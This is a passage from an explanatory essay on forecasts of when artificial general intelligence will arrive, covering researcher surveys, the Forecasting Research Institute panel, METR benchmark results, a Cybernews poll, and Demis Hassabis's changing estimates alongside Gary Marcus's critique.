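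The conference surveys are much larger than the one in 2009. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and found that most groups had replied at similar rates, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated. For the 2024 round, the surveyors wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The leading AI companies now publish less at these conferences, so this sample probably contains too few of the people who have seen the strongest models. The replies were also more than 18 months old when the results appeared in September 2026.

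Even in a large sample, the answer depends heavily on the wording. When the surveyors asked in 2024 about machines being able to take over every occupation, rather than every task, the date was 2098 instead of 2042. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close, and the surveyors could not fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the later date has been moving closer, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 a year later. Because the wording affects the dates so much, the direction of change is better evidence than any single date.

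Extrapolating from past progress would have worked even less well. From about 2012 the economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability in twenty years. About half answered between 5% and 10%. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two centuries or more. Progress then sped up, which no one could have predicted by assuming a steady pace.

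The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, answered its latest AGI question in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

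The date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Treating the median answers as one person's, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40,

so the date for an even chance is several years later, at around 2057.

The panel's forecast was also for when more than half of its members would agree that AGI existed, so the date includes however long they take to agree. On a similar question, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A critic writing as titotal objected that the experts had estimated what share of the panel would later describe progress as rapid, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* now gives the figure in those terms.

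On questions with a definite answer, the experts have underestimated how fast AI would improve. The same survey included a question about a benchmark by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. At the time, the best model could do software tasks that would take a person about an hour and a half, with 80% success. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

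The Cybernews survey of October 2026 is the newest and the most optimistic. Of its 103 respondents, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. The survey defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than outperforming top professionals in every office job. 52.4% of respondents thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought it already existed or expected it within five years, at least 18% must have held both views.

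### Hassabis's estimate

Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and others in 2010, also expects breakthroughs and expects AGI soon. In January 2026 he put it five to ten years away. By late spring he was giving 2030, "plus or minus a year". In October he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected it within two to three years, in an interview Mint reprinted as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

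His definition requires a system to have all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists. According to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), he proposes testing whether an AI could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 using only what people knew by 1901. This would be a fair test of originality but hard to run, because the surviving text from before 1901 is a tiny fraction of what today's models train on.

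In an April interview, summarised in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he also named three problems with AI models. They do not go on learning from experience, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they still make elementary mistakes in reasoning. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* adds that they lack long-term planning and consistency, since a model may solve a problem and then fail when somebody phrases it slightly differently.

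He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that larger versions of existing systems might be enough to fix such problems, but he was inclined to think one or two more big innovations were necessary. That makes his date less certain than it may appear, because nobody can know when a breakthrough will come. He is also chief scientist of Google's parent company, which sells AI, and he has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention.

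In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Gary Marcus (2026) argues that Hassabis was right in January and has been wrong since. Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition and predicts, for the reasons Hassabis gave, that no machine will meet it this decade. They largely agree about what machines lack but disagree about how long it will take to develop. In October 2009, the Knoxville group had already listed much of what is missing, including planning, memory and continual learning, among the things a general intelligence would need.
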